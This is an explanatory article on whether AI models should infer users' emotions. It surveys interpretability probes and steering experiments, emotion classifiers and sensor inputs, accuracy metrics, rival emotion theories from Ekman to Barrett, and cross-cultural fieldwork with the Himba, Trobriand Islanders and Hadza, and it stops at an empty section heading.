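# Should Language Models Infer Users' Emotions? The Evidence from Emotion Science

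## What does an assistant do when it infers a user's emotion?

Emotion inference is any step in which a system estimates what a user feels beyond what the user has said outright. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do this in ordinary conversation. They run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People often express some feeling when they write to these assistants about unfinished work, symptoms or break-ups, and the replies tend to change accordingly. Scientists who study emotion still disagree about what emotions are and how much of them an outsider can detect, so this section looks closely at what happens between a user's message and an assistant's reply.

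Suppose a user spends the afternoon on a report with an assistant's help, learns that the figures were old, and types, "Fine. I'll redo the whole report tonight." The user may be furious, worn out, or simply stating a plan. The assistant can respond only to the content and propose an order of work for the evening. It can also do this while changing its manner without comment, for example by using shorter sentences and apologizing. It can name a feeling ("You sound frustrated") or ask whether tonight is realistic. It can save a note for later sessions that this user gets upset about rework. If upstream software scores the message as a sign of serious distress, the assistant can even drop the report and offer a crisis line, though that would be clearly inappropriate here.

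A user who isn't frustrated can correct an assistant that says "You sound frustrated", but not one that changes its tone without the user noticing or writes a note the user never sees.

### What the user said and what the system adds

If the user had written "I'm frustrated", the assistant would only have had to read a stated feeling. Concluding from "Fine" that the user is frustrated is an inference, and apologising because of it is an action. In practice, a system can infer a user's mood without acting on it, or be gentle with everybody without inferring anyone's mood.

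How much an assistant has to infer depends on how the user expresses the emotion. *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (Bonard and Cortal, 2024) uses a distinction from the linguist Raphael Micheli. A writer can label an emotion ("I am happy today"), display it through features such as interjections and punctuation ("Ah! That's great!"), or suggest it by describing a situation ("She gave me a gift"). Labels require the least inference. An interjection like "Damn!" shows that the speaker feels something, but it could be a response to a nice compliment or a parking fine. A described situation can suggest almost any emotion. In the paper's example, "The ship has black sails" would usually just describe a ship, but it conveys grief when the speaker is Aegeus, the king in Greek legend for whom black sails mean that his son is dead. Readers infer the grief from what they share with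 the speaker and what they expect people to mention. An assistant that can see the afternoon's conversation has some of that background, but it doesn't know the user's boss or that the user types "Fine" to mean yes.

Even when a user names an emotion, it may not be the one they feel, since people write "I'm fine" when they are not. Felt emotion, which a person experiences, can therefore differ from expressed emotion, which their face, voice or words convey. Researchers usually measure felt emotion through self-report, the person's own account of what they feel or meant to express. For expressed emotion, they usually use observer labels, the emotions that other people or a model assign to a face, a recording or a text. A self-report can also be wrong, but it comes from the person concerned.

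Researchers also describe affect (the general term for emotions, moods and feelings of pleasantness or unpleasantness) with numbers instead of names. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Activation, which many papers call arousal, is how calm or stirred up the person feels. Bonard and Cortal give the example "His voice soothes me", which an annotator might score 4 out of 5 for valence and 1 out of 5 for activation. The message about the report probably has low valence. We can't tell its activation, which would be high if the writer is angry and low if the writer has given up.

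### Emotion information inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention units bring in information from other tokens and feed-forward units process the result. Nobody programs in an emotion detector. To test whether the layers contain emotion information anyway, researchers record the numbers at one layer (the activations) and train a simple classifier (a probe) to predict an emotion from them.

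Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, did this with ten openly available models from five families. The texts were short accounts by people whom researchers had asked to describe an event that made them feel a particular emotion, so the labels are self-reports. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled pride. The probes improved from layer to layer until about the middle of each model. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, they peaked at layer 10 of 16.

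A probe can show that a model contains information about emotion, but not that the model uses it, so Tak and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations. They ran the model on one text, copied activations from a few neighbouring layers, and pasted them into a run on a second text with a different emotion. When they copied the activations of attention units in the middle layers, the model often labelled the second text with the first text's emotion. Copying attention activations from other layers had little effect. As a check, they repeated the experiment with a task that had the same form but no emotional content, naming the first word of the text, and found that the last layers mattered most.

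Their other intervention drew on appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event, for example as unfair or uncontrollable, which on some theories shapes the emotion. The writers had also rated their events on such scales. For each scale, Tak and colleagues found the direction in the activations that best predicted the rating, and removed whatever it shared with the other scales, which left a vector *z*. They then altered the activation *x* during processing:

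*x* ← *x* + β · *z* / ‖*z*‖

Here β sets the strength and sign of the push. At layer 9 of the small Llama model, pushing towards "someone else caused this" led to more answers of anger, and pushing the other way led to more answers of guilt. Pushing towards pleasantness led to more answers of joy and pride. The same pushes in early layers changed the answers in ways that made no psychological sense, and in the last layers they had little effect.

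This is good evidence that these models work out an emotion label partway through processing, using something like appraisals. But the prompts were requests to name an emotion, which a user who wants help with a report doesn't make, and the analysis kept only texts on which the model's answer matched the writer's.

There is more direct evidence for that situation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one direction per emotion. Then they measured those directions while the model processed ordinary requests. The "sad" direction became more active on a message about a dog that had died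 that morning, and "desperate" on one about an eviction notice, though neither message named the emotion or asked for a label. In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, "terrified" became more active in the later layers. The user in that message is cheerful and the activation was a response to the danger, so an active emotion concept doesn't by itself show that the model has inferred how the user feels.

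One of their test messages is close to the example above: "I have to write yet another boring report about quarterly sales figures." Claude's reply began cheerfully, saying that boring reports are still worth doing well. Across eight such messages, the emotion pattern at the end of the user's text was only weakly related to the pattern just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). In further tests on dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The same directions applied to users, assistants and invented characters. They also searched for a pattern that represents one person's emotional state throughout a conversation and found none they trusted, though the model can look back at earlier words when needed.

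Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, studied a small Llama model while it wrote short replies to emotional messages, again without being asked to label the emotion. Words identified from the model's activations as related to the emotion got 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the message. They note that this does not prove the words influenced the reply. On a separate set of texts, their best probe picked the correct emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

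That nine-point gap is not large, which raises the worry that probes mostly detect vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives this worry some support. It repeated Anthropic's story procedure, including the ban on naming the emotion, but represented each story without a language model, as an average of fixed word vectors that are the same in every sentence. These averages still assigned 41–51% of stories to the right one of twelve emotions, where uniform guessing gives 8.3%. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, found evidence against the worry. He wrote 96 scenes without emotion words, such as a table set for two with an urn across from the untouched plate, and ran them through six models. Probes separated these from neutral scenes without error. They were 1–7% worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed than they were with texts full of emotion words.

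On balance, the vocabulary explanation explains much of the probe results but not the interventions, and it has trouble with the Tylenol test, where only a number changes. Keeman's result also suggests that a model reading "Fine. I'll redo the whole report tonight." may detect that something is wrong more reliably than it identifies what is wrong. Keeman's scenes were designed to be unmistakable, though, so the result may not hold for a message this ambiguous.

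### A separate classifier that feeds the assistant

Developers can run a classifier on the user's message and pass the result to the assistant as text, rather than rely on whatever representation of emotion forms inside the network. The classifier can be a language model with narrow instructions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) includes such a prompt, which it used for research. The prompt tells the model to identify the emotions "expressed" in a text, choose from 28 labels, and return nothing else. If the text expresses no specific emotion, the model must answer "neutral". There is no label for "cannot tell", so a text that expresses no emotion and a text the model can't interpret may well both be labelled "neutral".

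Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, used a classifier of this sort in a WhatsApp coach for physical activity. The classifier looks for openings such as "I could have done better", and its label determines which reply strategies go into the instructions for GPT-4o, the language model that writes the reply. The coach also asks users to rate their own stress from 0 to 5 and offers a relaxation exercise at 2 or above, which doesn't require inferring their emotions.

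The classifier may also use input other than the user's words. In *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025), a camera films the user, and a commercial program called FaceReader scores the face for emotions, valence and arousal. Once a second, the software keeps only the strongest emotion. When the user sends a message, it takes a majority vote over three seconds and averages valence and arousal. The language model then receives the message with a prefix like "Sadness, Intensity=0.6, Valence=-0.4, Arousal=0.3".

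The assistant then follows fixed instructions. It should use a calm and reassuring tone when valence is low and shorter sentences when arousal is high. If the user's face and words disagree, it should gently mention the mismatch and ask about it. If the user mentions self-harm, it must abandon the script and give a standard safety answer. The server also logs every message with its emotional annotations. This one small system, which its makers tried out on five people, therefore does nearly everything an assistant could do with the message about the report. However, it infers emotion from faces, and FaceReader's accuracy is not evidence of how well a model can infer emotion from text.

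Most of the uncertainty in an emotion reading is lost before the reading reaches the language model. If a face scores slightly higher for sadness than for anger, the model receives only the label "Sadness".

### Voice and sensor signals

Speech carries pitch, pace and loudness along with the words. Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, built a voice assistant that can use these cues and can also take a reading from an outside source. A tokenizer turns the user's speech into sound tokens, 12.5 per second. A language model with nine billion parameters (GLM-4-Voice) takes these tokens and produces new ones for the answer, which a decoder turns into audio. The model doesn't need a written transcript, so it can receive the user's tone of voice as well as the words.

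The outside reading is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for valence and one for arousal, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. It can come from a camera, from brain or heart signals, from skin conductance, or from the user's own description. Each source has its own classifier, which gives a probability *p* for every emotion on its list. Every emotion *k* also has a fixed position μ on the valence–arousal plane, and the system takes the weighted average:

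*ẑ* = Σₖ *p*ₖ · μₖ

With made-up coordinates of (−0.8, −0.4) for sad and (0, 0) for neutral, a classifier output of 60% sad and 40% neutral becomes (−0.48, −0.24), a milder sadness. This average keeps some of the uncertainty that a single label discards, but it can also place a split between happy and sad near the same point as a confident prediction of neutral. Dindar and colleagues themselves warn that one point cannot fully represent blended emotions and that no universal mapping from emotion names to coordinates exists.

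The training data consisted of about 18,000 synthetic exchanges. A third of these paired 500 neutral questions with twelve answers each, one for each of twelve supposed emotions, so that only the coordinates could determine the manner of the answer. A third of the emotional examples omitted the coordinates, so the model had to rely on the voice. Likewise, when the model is used without a sensor, the system prompt omits the coordinates and the model infers affect from the speech.

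Errors in the coordinates carry through to the answer. When the researchers added random noise to them, an automated judge's score for how well the answers fitted the intended emotion fell from 4.32 out of 5 to 3.79 at the lowest noise level and to 3.30 at the highest. The experimenters assigned the intended emotion, so these scores measure how well the model followed the signal it was given, not whether that signal matches what a real user feels.

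### What a developer can switch off

Some of this is easy to forbid. A developer can unplug the camera, delete the classifier, or leave the coordinates out of the prompt. Storage is also easy to forbid, because a lasting note about a user needs software outside the network. Li and colleagues' coach, for example, keeps dated summaries of past conversations in a database, and the database's owner can decide what goes in. Naming the user's emotion is a little harder to police, but anyone can search the replies for phrases like "You sound frustrated".

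A ban on silent use is harder to check, since no single reply shows what the assistant would have written to a calmer user. Checking it requires sending the same request in different emotional versions and comparing the answers. Dindar and colleagues ran such a comparison, though they wanted the answers to differ. When only the stated emotion changed, the overlap in wording between their model's answers was 0.22 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.65 for the least responsive of the other models.

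Developers can already carry out a rule against storing, naming or using an inference about a user's emotion, with difficulty rising in that order, but mostly not a rule against forming one, at least for a model that has to understand what people write. Li and colleagues made a "non-empathetic" version of their coach by instructing GPT-4o not to respond empathetically. That instruction applies to the reply and does not stop the model from processing "I could have done better" as it otherwise would. The thirteen participants often had trouble telling the versions apart. To prevent the inference itself, a developer would have to remove emotion information from the middle of the network. Tak and colleagues did something like this when they blanked out the attention units there, and the model got worse at labelling emotions. It is unclear what else the model got worse at, and the researchers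 advise testing general language ability after any intervention that gives a model a trait or mood. Since Sofroniew and colleagues found the same directions at work for users and for characters in stories, a model that could not register a user's anger would probably also have trouble following a novel.

### How researchers score a reading

Researchers evaluate an inference by comparing it with a label, and what the score means depends on the kind of label. Agreement with self-reports is evidence about how well a system infers felt emotion, while agreement with observer labels is evidence about how well it infers expressed emotion. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

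In a hypothetical set of 100 messages, 20 come from writers who report that they were frustrated. A classifier flags 25 messages, including 15 of those 20. It misses the other five, wrongly flags ten, and correctly leaves the remaining 70 unflagged.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are true cases | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Recall | Share of true cases that the classifier flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
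| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | The medical name for recall | 75% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the classifier leaves alone | 70 of 80, or 87.5% |
| Positive predictive value | The medical name for precision, the share of alarms that are true | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level | (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57 |
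| Concordance correlation coefficient | Agreement between two sets of numerical ratings, with a penalty for a shifted or stretched scale | Users rate their valence 1, 2, 3 and a model gives 3, 4, 5: 0.25 |

Kappa counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce. The classifier and the writers agree on 85 of the 100 messages, but a classifier that flagged a quarter of all messages at random would agree with the writers on 65, because most writers are not frustrated and most messages go unflagged.

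The concordance coefficient plays a similar role for valence and activation. For two sets of ratings, it equals twice their covariance divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. In the last row of the table, the model's ratings rise exactly in step with the users', so an ordinary correlation would be 1. But each of the model's ratings is two points too high, so the concordance coefficient is only 0.25.

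Positive predictive value also depends on how common what is being detected is, so sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine it. Suppose the same classifier, with 75% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity, runs on 10,000 messages, of which only 100 come from frustrated writers. It catches 75 of them and raises about 1,240 false alarms, so fewer than 6% of its alarms are now true.

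## What do emotion scientists disagree about?

Emotion scientists disagree about what an emotion label such as "anger" refers to. Some think it refers to a distinct state with its own biology and signals, while others think it covers a varied collection of events that English speakers have learned to group together. Barrett and Lida remark in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that after about 150 years of work the field agrees on little except that emotions deserve study. Most of the argument has been about faces, so its conclusions apply only in part to written messages.

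A made-up case makes the theories easier to compare. In a meeting, Maria watches a colleague present her analysis to their manager as his own. Her brows draw together for a moment, and then she smiles. Afterwards she writes to the colleague, "Nice talk. Next time, tell me before you use my slides."

### Basic emotion theory, old and new

Basic emotion theory is the view that a small set of emotions evolved, each with a characteristic expression shared by all humans. Ekman, its best-known defender, lists anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise in *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992). On this view, each emotion helped our ancestors deal quickly with a recurring problem, such as a danger or a loss. A rapid, automatic evaluation of an event starts the emotion, and the face, body and behaviour then respond together.

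Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 angry expressions, which share lowered and drawn-together brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. Other details depend on what provoked the anger and on whether the person is controlling or faking it. Maria's brows fit this description, but her smile doesn't. Ekman would probably explain the smile with a display rule, a social norm about which feelings to show in which company. He said less about emotion words, but he thought many of them name variations within one family (perhaps "annoyed" and "furious" for anger), and he saw no reason for everyday vocabulary to match the basic emotions exactly.

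Critics object that display rules make the theory hard to test. In *Debate* (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015), four psychologists from rival camps answer each other's arguments in writing. One of them, James Russell, discusses an experiment in which American and Japanese viewers reacted similarly to a disgusting film when alone, but differently in company. Ekman attributed the difference to display rules. Russell replies that nobody had specified a rule in advance, and that the only sign of one was the absence of the predicted face. If Maria's frown counts as anger and her smile counts as hidden anger, no face she makes can count against the theory. To meet the objection, a defender would have to say beforehand who in her office hides anger from whom.

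Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend a revised version of the theory, concede that the correlation between an emotion's characteristic facial muscle movements and people's reports of feeling it is .25 to .40, so the movements account for roughly 6% to 16% of the variation in the reports. They also accept that the classic faces are rarer than earlier researchers assumed. Their version covers about 20 states and includes voice, gaze, posture and touch as they unfold over time. Some of these states have no distinctive facial expression. Gratitude, for example, has no distinctive vocal sound either, but people can communicate it by touch. Keltner and Cordaro would want to see Maria's whole sequence of frown, smile, tone and posture, and to know whether she outranks her colleague.

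Keltner has also worked with the psychologist Alan Cowen on semantic space theory, which treats an emotion as a position in a space with many dimensions, such as anger, disappointment and surprise. Maria could feel all three to some degree. Ekman denied that the boundaries between emotion families are fuzzy, whereas *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) reports that expressions blend gradually into one another and that their meanings change just as gradually. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) draws on 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from viewers in North America, Europe and Japan. The viewers' faces predicted at least 12 of the 21 dimensions of the feelings they reported, despite "massive individual differences". Cowen has a commercial interest in this research because he founded Hume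 AI, an emotion-AI company that presents it on its website.

### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists start from what an event means to the person. In Klaus Scherer's version, a person rapidly checks whether the event is new or unpleasant, whether it obstructs a goal, who caused it, whether they can do anything about it, and whether it breaks a norm. Each result changes the body, voice and face, and the emotion consists of these changes. Maria's brows would draw together because something is in her way, and she might make the same movement at a jammed printer. Her message is better evidence of how she sees the event, because it implies that the colleague was responsible, that he should have asked, and that she expects to have some say next time.

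*The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) explains that appraisal theorists disagree with each other. Some think that appraisals set off one of a few universal emotions, which makes their view compatible with Ekman's. Scherer thinks there can be as many emotions as there are patterns of appraisal, and that "anger" names patterns that come up often. Barrett and Lida reject the idea that appraisals cause emotions. For them, "unfair" describes how Maria experiences the situation while she is angry. This disagreement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how she sees the event. Tak and colleagues pushed language models towards "someone else caused this", but their results don't settle the disagreement, because the models learned from how people write about anger, not from what produces it.

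### Core affect and constructed emotion

Russell's own theory begins with core affect, which *Using the theory of constructed emotion* describes as a blend of valence and arousal, separate from any specific emotion. Maria's core affect is unpleasant and activated, but it would also be unpleasant and activated if she feared losing her job. Further components make the episode anger, such as blaming the colleague, a faster pulse and an urge to confront him. Russell argues that such components also occur separately and that no single mechanism produces them all. He suspects, for instance, that frightened people widen their eyes because they are looking for an escape route. If so, people who search without fear would widen their eyes too, and frightened people who don't search would not.

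On this account, Maria feels angry when she categorises her state using a concept she has learned, and her words reflect the categories of her language. Russell compares the concept of emotion to that of a constellation. The stars in a constellation and their arrangement are real, but grouping them this way explains nothing in astronomy.

*The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion* (Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues, 2020) found that emotion categories predicted brain responses to emotional videos better than dimensions such as valence did. This counts against describing experience with only two dimensions. It is less of a problem for Russell, who accepts that people sort their feelings into categories and doubts only that these categories are useful units for science.

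Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives the brain's predictions a larger role. To keep the body supplied with energy in a world it can only partly predict, the brain combines features of similar past situations into predictions about what to do and what incoming signals mean. It corrects these predictions when the signals don't fit. If the features come from past instances of anger, the new episode becomes an instance of anger. Those instances share a goal, such as removing an obstacle, punishing someone or appearing powerful, but need not share a bodily pattern. Valence and activation are summaries that the brain computes along the way, not what emotions are built from.

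Barrett and Lida therefore expect that an angry person may scowl, shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and that anger may sometimes even feel pleasant. A smile meant to intimidate can express anger, so Maria's smile doesn't need a display rule to explain it. Her words could likewise be polite or hostile, depending on what has worked for her before. Russell's complaint about display rules also applies here, because a theory that allows any face is hard to refute. Barrett and Lida answer that the variation is structured and should follow a person's situation, goals and history, which researchers can check by measuring the same people in many situations.

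### Faces as social signals

Alan Fridlund, the fourth participant in the debate, leaves emotion out of the explanation. In his behavioural ecology view, a facial display is a move in a social negotiation. A threat face signals that an attack may follow if the other person doesn't change course. Maria's frown would be a warning and her smile an offer to keep the peace. Fridlund's theory is about facial displays, but Maria's message works in much the same way, with a compliment followed by a condition. What a display conveys depends on the exchange, so when Fridlund asks his wife about the weather and she scowls, he learns that the weather is lousy.

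Andrea Scarantino, the philosopher who moderated the debate, asked why a face couldn't convey both an emotion and an intention, since many theorists think an angry person is already prepared to act. Keltner and Cordaro think the two usually go together. Fridlund replied that he knows of no scientific method for confirming whether an emotion is present, and that his theory doesn't need one.

### What an observer could infer about Maria

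| Theory | Why other people in her place would react differently | What an observer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory, original | They have learned different display rules and differ in biology and experience | She is angry and hiding it |
| Basic emotion theory, revised | Temperament, culture and relationships also shape how people express an emotion | She is probably angry, perhaps with some disappointment |
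| Appraisal theory | They evaluate the event differently, for example because they regard slides as team property | She thinks the colleague treated her unfairly |
| Core affect | They have different combinations of components and different emotion concepts | She feels bad and stirred up |
| Constructed emotion | They have different goals, past experiences and concepts | She may be angry, but this is a guess that depends on context |
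| Behavioural ecology | They want different things from the colleague | She may confront him if he does it again |

All six inferences could be correct at once, but researchers would have to check them in different ways. They could ask Maria whether she was angry, how she felt or what she thought of the colleague's conduct. To test the prediction about confrontation, they would have to wait and see what she does.

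Emotion scientists also disagree about how much to rely on people's own reports of their emotions. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* argues that if emotions are constructed, researchers should prioritize self-reports, because no facial or bodily sign identifies an emotion consistently. Keltner and Cordaro object to relying on self-reports alone, since people give them after the event, filter them through their own judgement and use words that are hard to translate. If a classifier flags Maria as angry and she says she wasn't, the two sides may disagree about whether she or the classifier is wrong.

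### Four disputes that are easy to confuse

**Are emotions innate?** An emotion can be universal without being innate. Ekman himself points out that people everywhere may learn the same thing because they grow up under similar conditions. Fridlund adds that natural selection and culture can each produce uniformity or diversity. Keltner and Cordaro agree that these explanations will be hard to tell apart by studying expressions.

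Brain research hasn't settled the matter either. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, note that basic emotion researchers have given up looking for a single brain region for each emotion. Irish describes newer studies that found a distinguishable pattern of activity across the brain for each of six basic emotions. Constructionists reply that the same methods can distinguish brain responses to boats and containers, which evolution did not prepare us for. They accept that emotion has an evolutionary basis, but they think humans evolved general abilities to regulate the body and form categories, and that "anger" is one of the categories people form.

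**Are expressions universal?** Researchers use "universal" for claims of very different strength. In 1980 Ekman wrote that an undisguised emotion looks the same on everyone's face. A weaker claim is that people in every culture match certain faces to certain emotion words more often than chance. With six words to choose from, chance is about 17%, so people who chose the expected word 40% of the time would support the weaker claim even though they chose a different word most of the time. Russell accepts only "minimal universality", the claim that people everywhere use faces, along with whatever else they know, to infer something about others.

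Irish cites a survey in which 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion". Their agreement is compatible with any of these claims. Recent work in Ekman's tradition tends to be cautious. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had closely similar meanings across cultures. In *The expression of awe*, Keltner and Monroy (2026) claim "some degree of universality" for how people express awe and describe how cultures elaborate it in music, dance and art.

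**Do emotion words match across languages?** *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (Jackson, Watts et al., 2019) compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages. The researchers looked for words with two meanings, such as English "funny", which can mean "amusing" or "odd". If many related languages use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably regard the emotions as similar. Anger was closely linked to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but in Austronesian languages, such as Malay and Hawaiian, it was more closely linked to hate, badness and pride. Only 22% of languages had a word roughly equivalent to "fear", though gaps in the dictionaries of small languages probably make that figure too low.

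Even so, valence and activation helped to organise emotion words in all the language families. A translation of "Maria is angry" may therefore convey that she is upset better than it conveys the kind of upset that "angry" implies. These findings are about vocabulary, however, and people can have a category without a word for it. Van Heijst and colleagues describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Supplying the names didn't help them learn the categories.

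**Can anyone read a particular person?** Even a universal expression may be a poor guide to one person's feelings. Correlations of .25 to .40 could hold in every country and still leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained. But a friend who knows that Maria smiles when she is furious can recognize her anger from a sign that works for nobody else.

An observer can also guess an emotion from its correlation with a facial movement, without knowing what produces the correlation, as a theorist would want to. Scarantino asked Russell whether happiness might cause smiling in the sense that smoking causes cancer, by making it more likely. Russell replied that he knew of no evidence that emotion causes facial movements once other possible causes are ruled out. The quality of an observer's guess depends instead on how strong the correlation is and how common the emotion is in that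 situation.

### Agreement and attempts at reconciliation

None of the debaters defends a one-to-one match between expressions and emotions. Russell rejects it, and Keltner and Cordaro accept that even the expressions of anger and fear vary with the person and the context. Fridlund wouldn't accept Scarantino's phrasing of the question because he thinks scientists have no workable definition of a discrete emotion. The debaters also agree that context is important and that still photographs of posed faces miss much of what matters, though Keltner and Cordaro defend the photographs as a useful start. But *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (2025) points out that revised basic emotion theory still treats the classic faces as signals of specific emotions.

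Van Heijst and colleagues tried to bring basic emotion theory and constructed emotion theory closer together using four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about any trait: how it works, how it develops, what it is good for and how it evolved. They found that basic emotion theorists concentrate on how emotions evolved and constructionists on how they work. The two camps largely agree that emotions are good for helping an animal respond well to its circumstances. Van Heijst and colleagues conclude that basic emotion theory explains emotion, while constructed emotion theory explains feeling. If so, Ekman's theory would cover Maria's quickened pulse and readiness to act, and Barrett's would cover her experience of being angry.

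Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected the offer. They argue that it misrepresents their theory and that the two approaches are "intrinsically irreconcilable", because they rest on incompatible assumptions and require different methods of evaluation. They have a point about the misrepresentation, because in Barrett and Lida's account, the predictions that give Maria her experience also prepare her heart and muscles. The theory therefore can't be limited to explaining experience while Ekman's explains the body.

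Van Heijst and colleagues also mention a 2020 proposal by Jens Lange and colleagues that depends less on assigning each theory its own domain. It treats an emotion as a network in which components such as blame, a fast pulse and a frown can strengthen one another without a common cause. Researchers can then measure how strong the connections are. Strong connections that recur across people would favour basic emotion theory, while weak ones that change with the situation would favour Russell's and Barrett's views.

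## Do faces and voices show what people feel, in every culture?

In the late 1960s Ekman and Friesen took photographs of posed faces to the Fore, a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. They wanted observers with little contact with the West, because people elsewhere might have learned to read the same expressions from films and magazines. In the experiment they published in 1971, 189 adults and 130 children heard very short stories, such as one about a person whose child had died. Adults then picked the matching face from three photographs, and children from two. Most people picked the expected face for most stories, though the adults often failed to tell fear from surprise. Psychologists came to treat this result as the main evidence that all humans recognise the same expressions.

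A task like this makes agreement easy to reach. Suppose an observer can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but can't make finer distinctions. If she has to match five emotion words to a smile, a scowl, a pout, a gasp and a wrinkled nose, she will get the smile right and guess the other four, scoring 40% on average, twice what blind guessing would give. If she sees one person smiling and one scowling and only has to say which is happy, she will be right every time.

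Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, describe other ways that fixed options raise agreement. Observers who are sure about some faces can match the rest by elimination, and when no word fits, they can choose the closest one. After hearing a story about a dangerous animal, they may choose the wide-eyed face only because a person in that situation would be looking hard at something. In one experiment, fixed options even made invented emotion categories with made-up vocal sounds look universal. When Charles Darwin asked people to describe photographs of expressions in their own words, their answers varied widely. He then sent contacts abroad questions that already named the emotion, such as whether shame causes a blush.

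The early evidence also has problems. Two publications on the Sadong of Borneo report the same sample size and exactly the same pattern of errors, but one describes participants choosing from a fixed list of emotion words and the other describes free labelling. Ekman later indicated that he had not used free labelling, which would mean the samples were different. Gendron and colleagues add that the Fore had dealt with settlers and missionaries for years before the psychologists arrived.

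### Fieldwork with fewer hints

Maria Gendron, Debi Roberson and colleagues (2014) asked Americans and Himba, who are herders and farmers in north-western Namibia, to sort photographs of posed faces into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same way. The Americans' piles resembled the expected grouping by emotion, but the Himba's did not. When the researchers supplied emotion words for the piles, both groups came closer to the expected pattern, though clear differences remained. The Himba often described what a face was doing, such as laughing or looking, but they rarely confused pleasant faces with unpleasant ones. The two Himba samples were small, with 26 and 28 adults.

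Studies of voices with the Himba had similar results. Disa Sauter and colleagues (2010) played sounds such as screams and laughs to Himba and British listeners, who matched them to stories. Each group recognised the other's sounds for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, but not its sounds for most other positive emotions. Gendron's team then asked Himba listeners to label Western sounds in their own words, and the listeners seldom gave the expected emotion words. When they chose between two sounds, they did better than chance only when the sounds differed in valence.

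Trobriand Islanders, who live off the coast of Papua New Guinea, disagreed with Western observers even when choosing from fixed options. Carlos Crivelli, Sergio Jarillo and colleagues (2016) asked 68 Trobriand children and adolescents to point to the person who felt a particular emotion. They matched smiles to happiness on 58% of trials, and the other faces to the expected emotions on 7% to 46%. Spanish children scored between 83% and 100% on the same task. In other tests, Trobriand adolescents thought a person with a wide-eyed gasp, the textbook expression of fear, was about to attack. Crivelli's group also showed adolescents photographs of spontaneous expressions by Fore people. The adolescents largely agreed with Americans about valence and activation, but not about which emotions the faces showed.

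The most detailed numbers come from the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who still hunted and gathered most of their food when Gendron and colleagues visited two of their camps in 2016. In the first experiment, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults looked at six photographs and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Americans gave the expected emotion word, or a synonym, 73% of the time, and the Hadza did so 24% of the time.

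The Hadza average combines very different results for different faces. About two thirds of the Hadza participants called the scowl angry, nearly the same share as among the Americans. But they also used their word for anger for pouts, gasps and wrinkled noses, and fewer than half of its uses were for the scowl. None called the wrinkled nose disgusted, and only 7% called the gasp afraid. Many named an action instead of a feeling. For example, 42% said the pouting person was crying.

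In the second experiment, 54 Hadza and 48 American adults heard a brief story that included an emotion word and chose between two faces. The researchers varied how the other face differed from the expected one. The table gives the estimated probability of choosing the expected face. Guessing would give 50%.

| The two faces differed in | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and activation | 80% | 90% |
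| Valence only | 77% | 87% |
| Activation only | 62% | 83% |
| Neither | 64% | 87% |

A standard correction for guessing, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa, lowers the Hadza's 80% to 61% and their 64% to 28%. Agreement therefore looks about twice as strong when people can use valence. The corrected 28% is close to the 24% from free labelling, although the pairs that matched in valence and activation tested only anger, fear and disgust. Contact with other cultures also mattered. Hadza who had been to school chose the gasping face for fear more often, and those with no schooling and little Swahili did not reliably do better than chance for anger or disgust.

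### How universalists can reply

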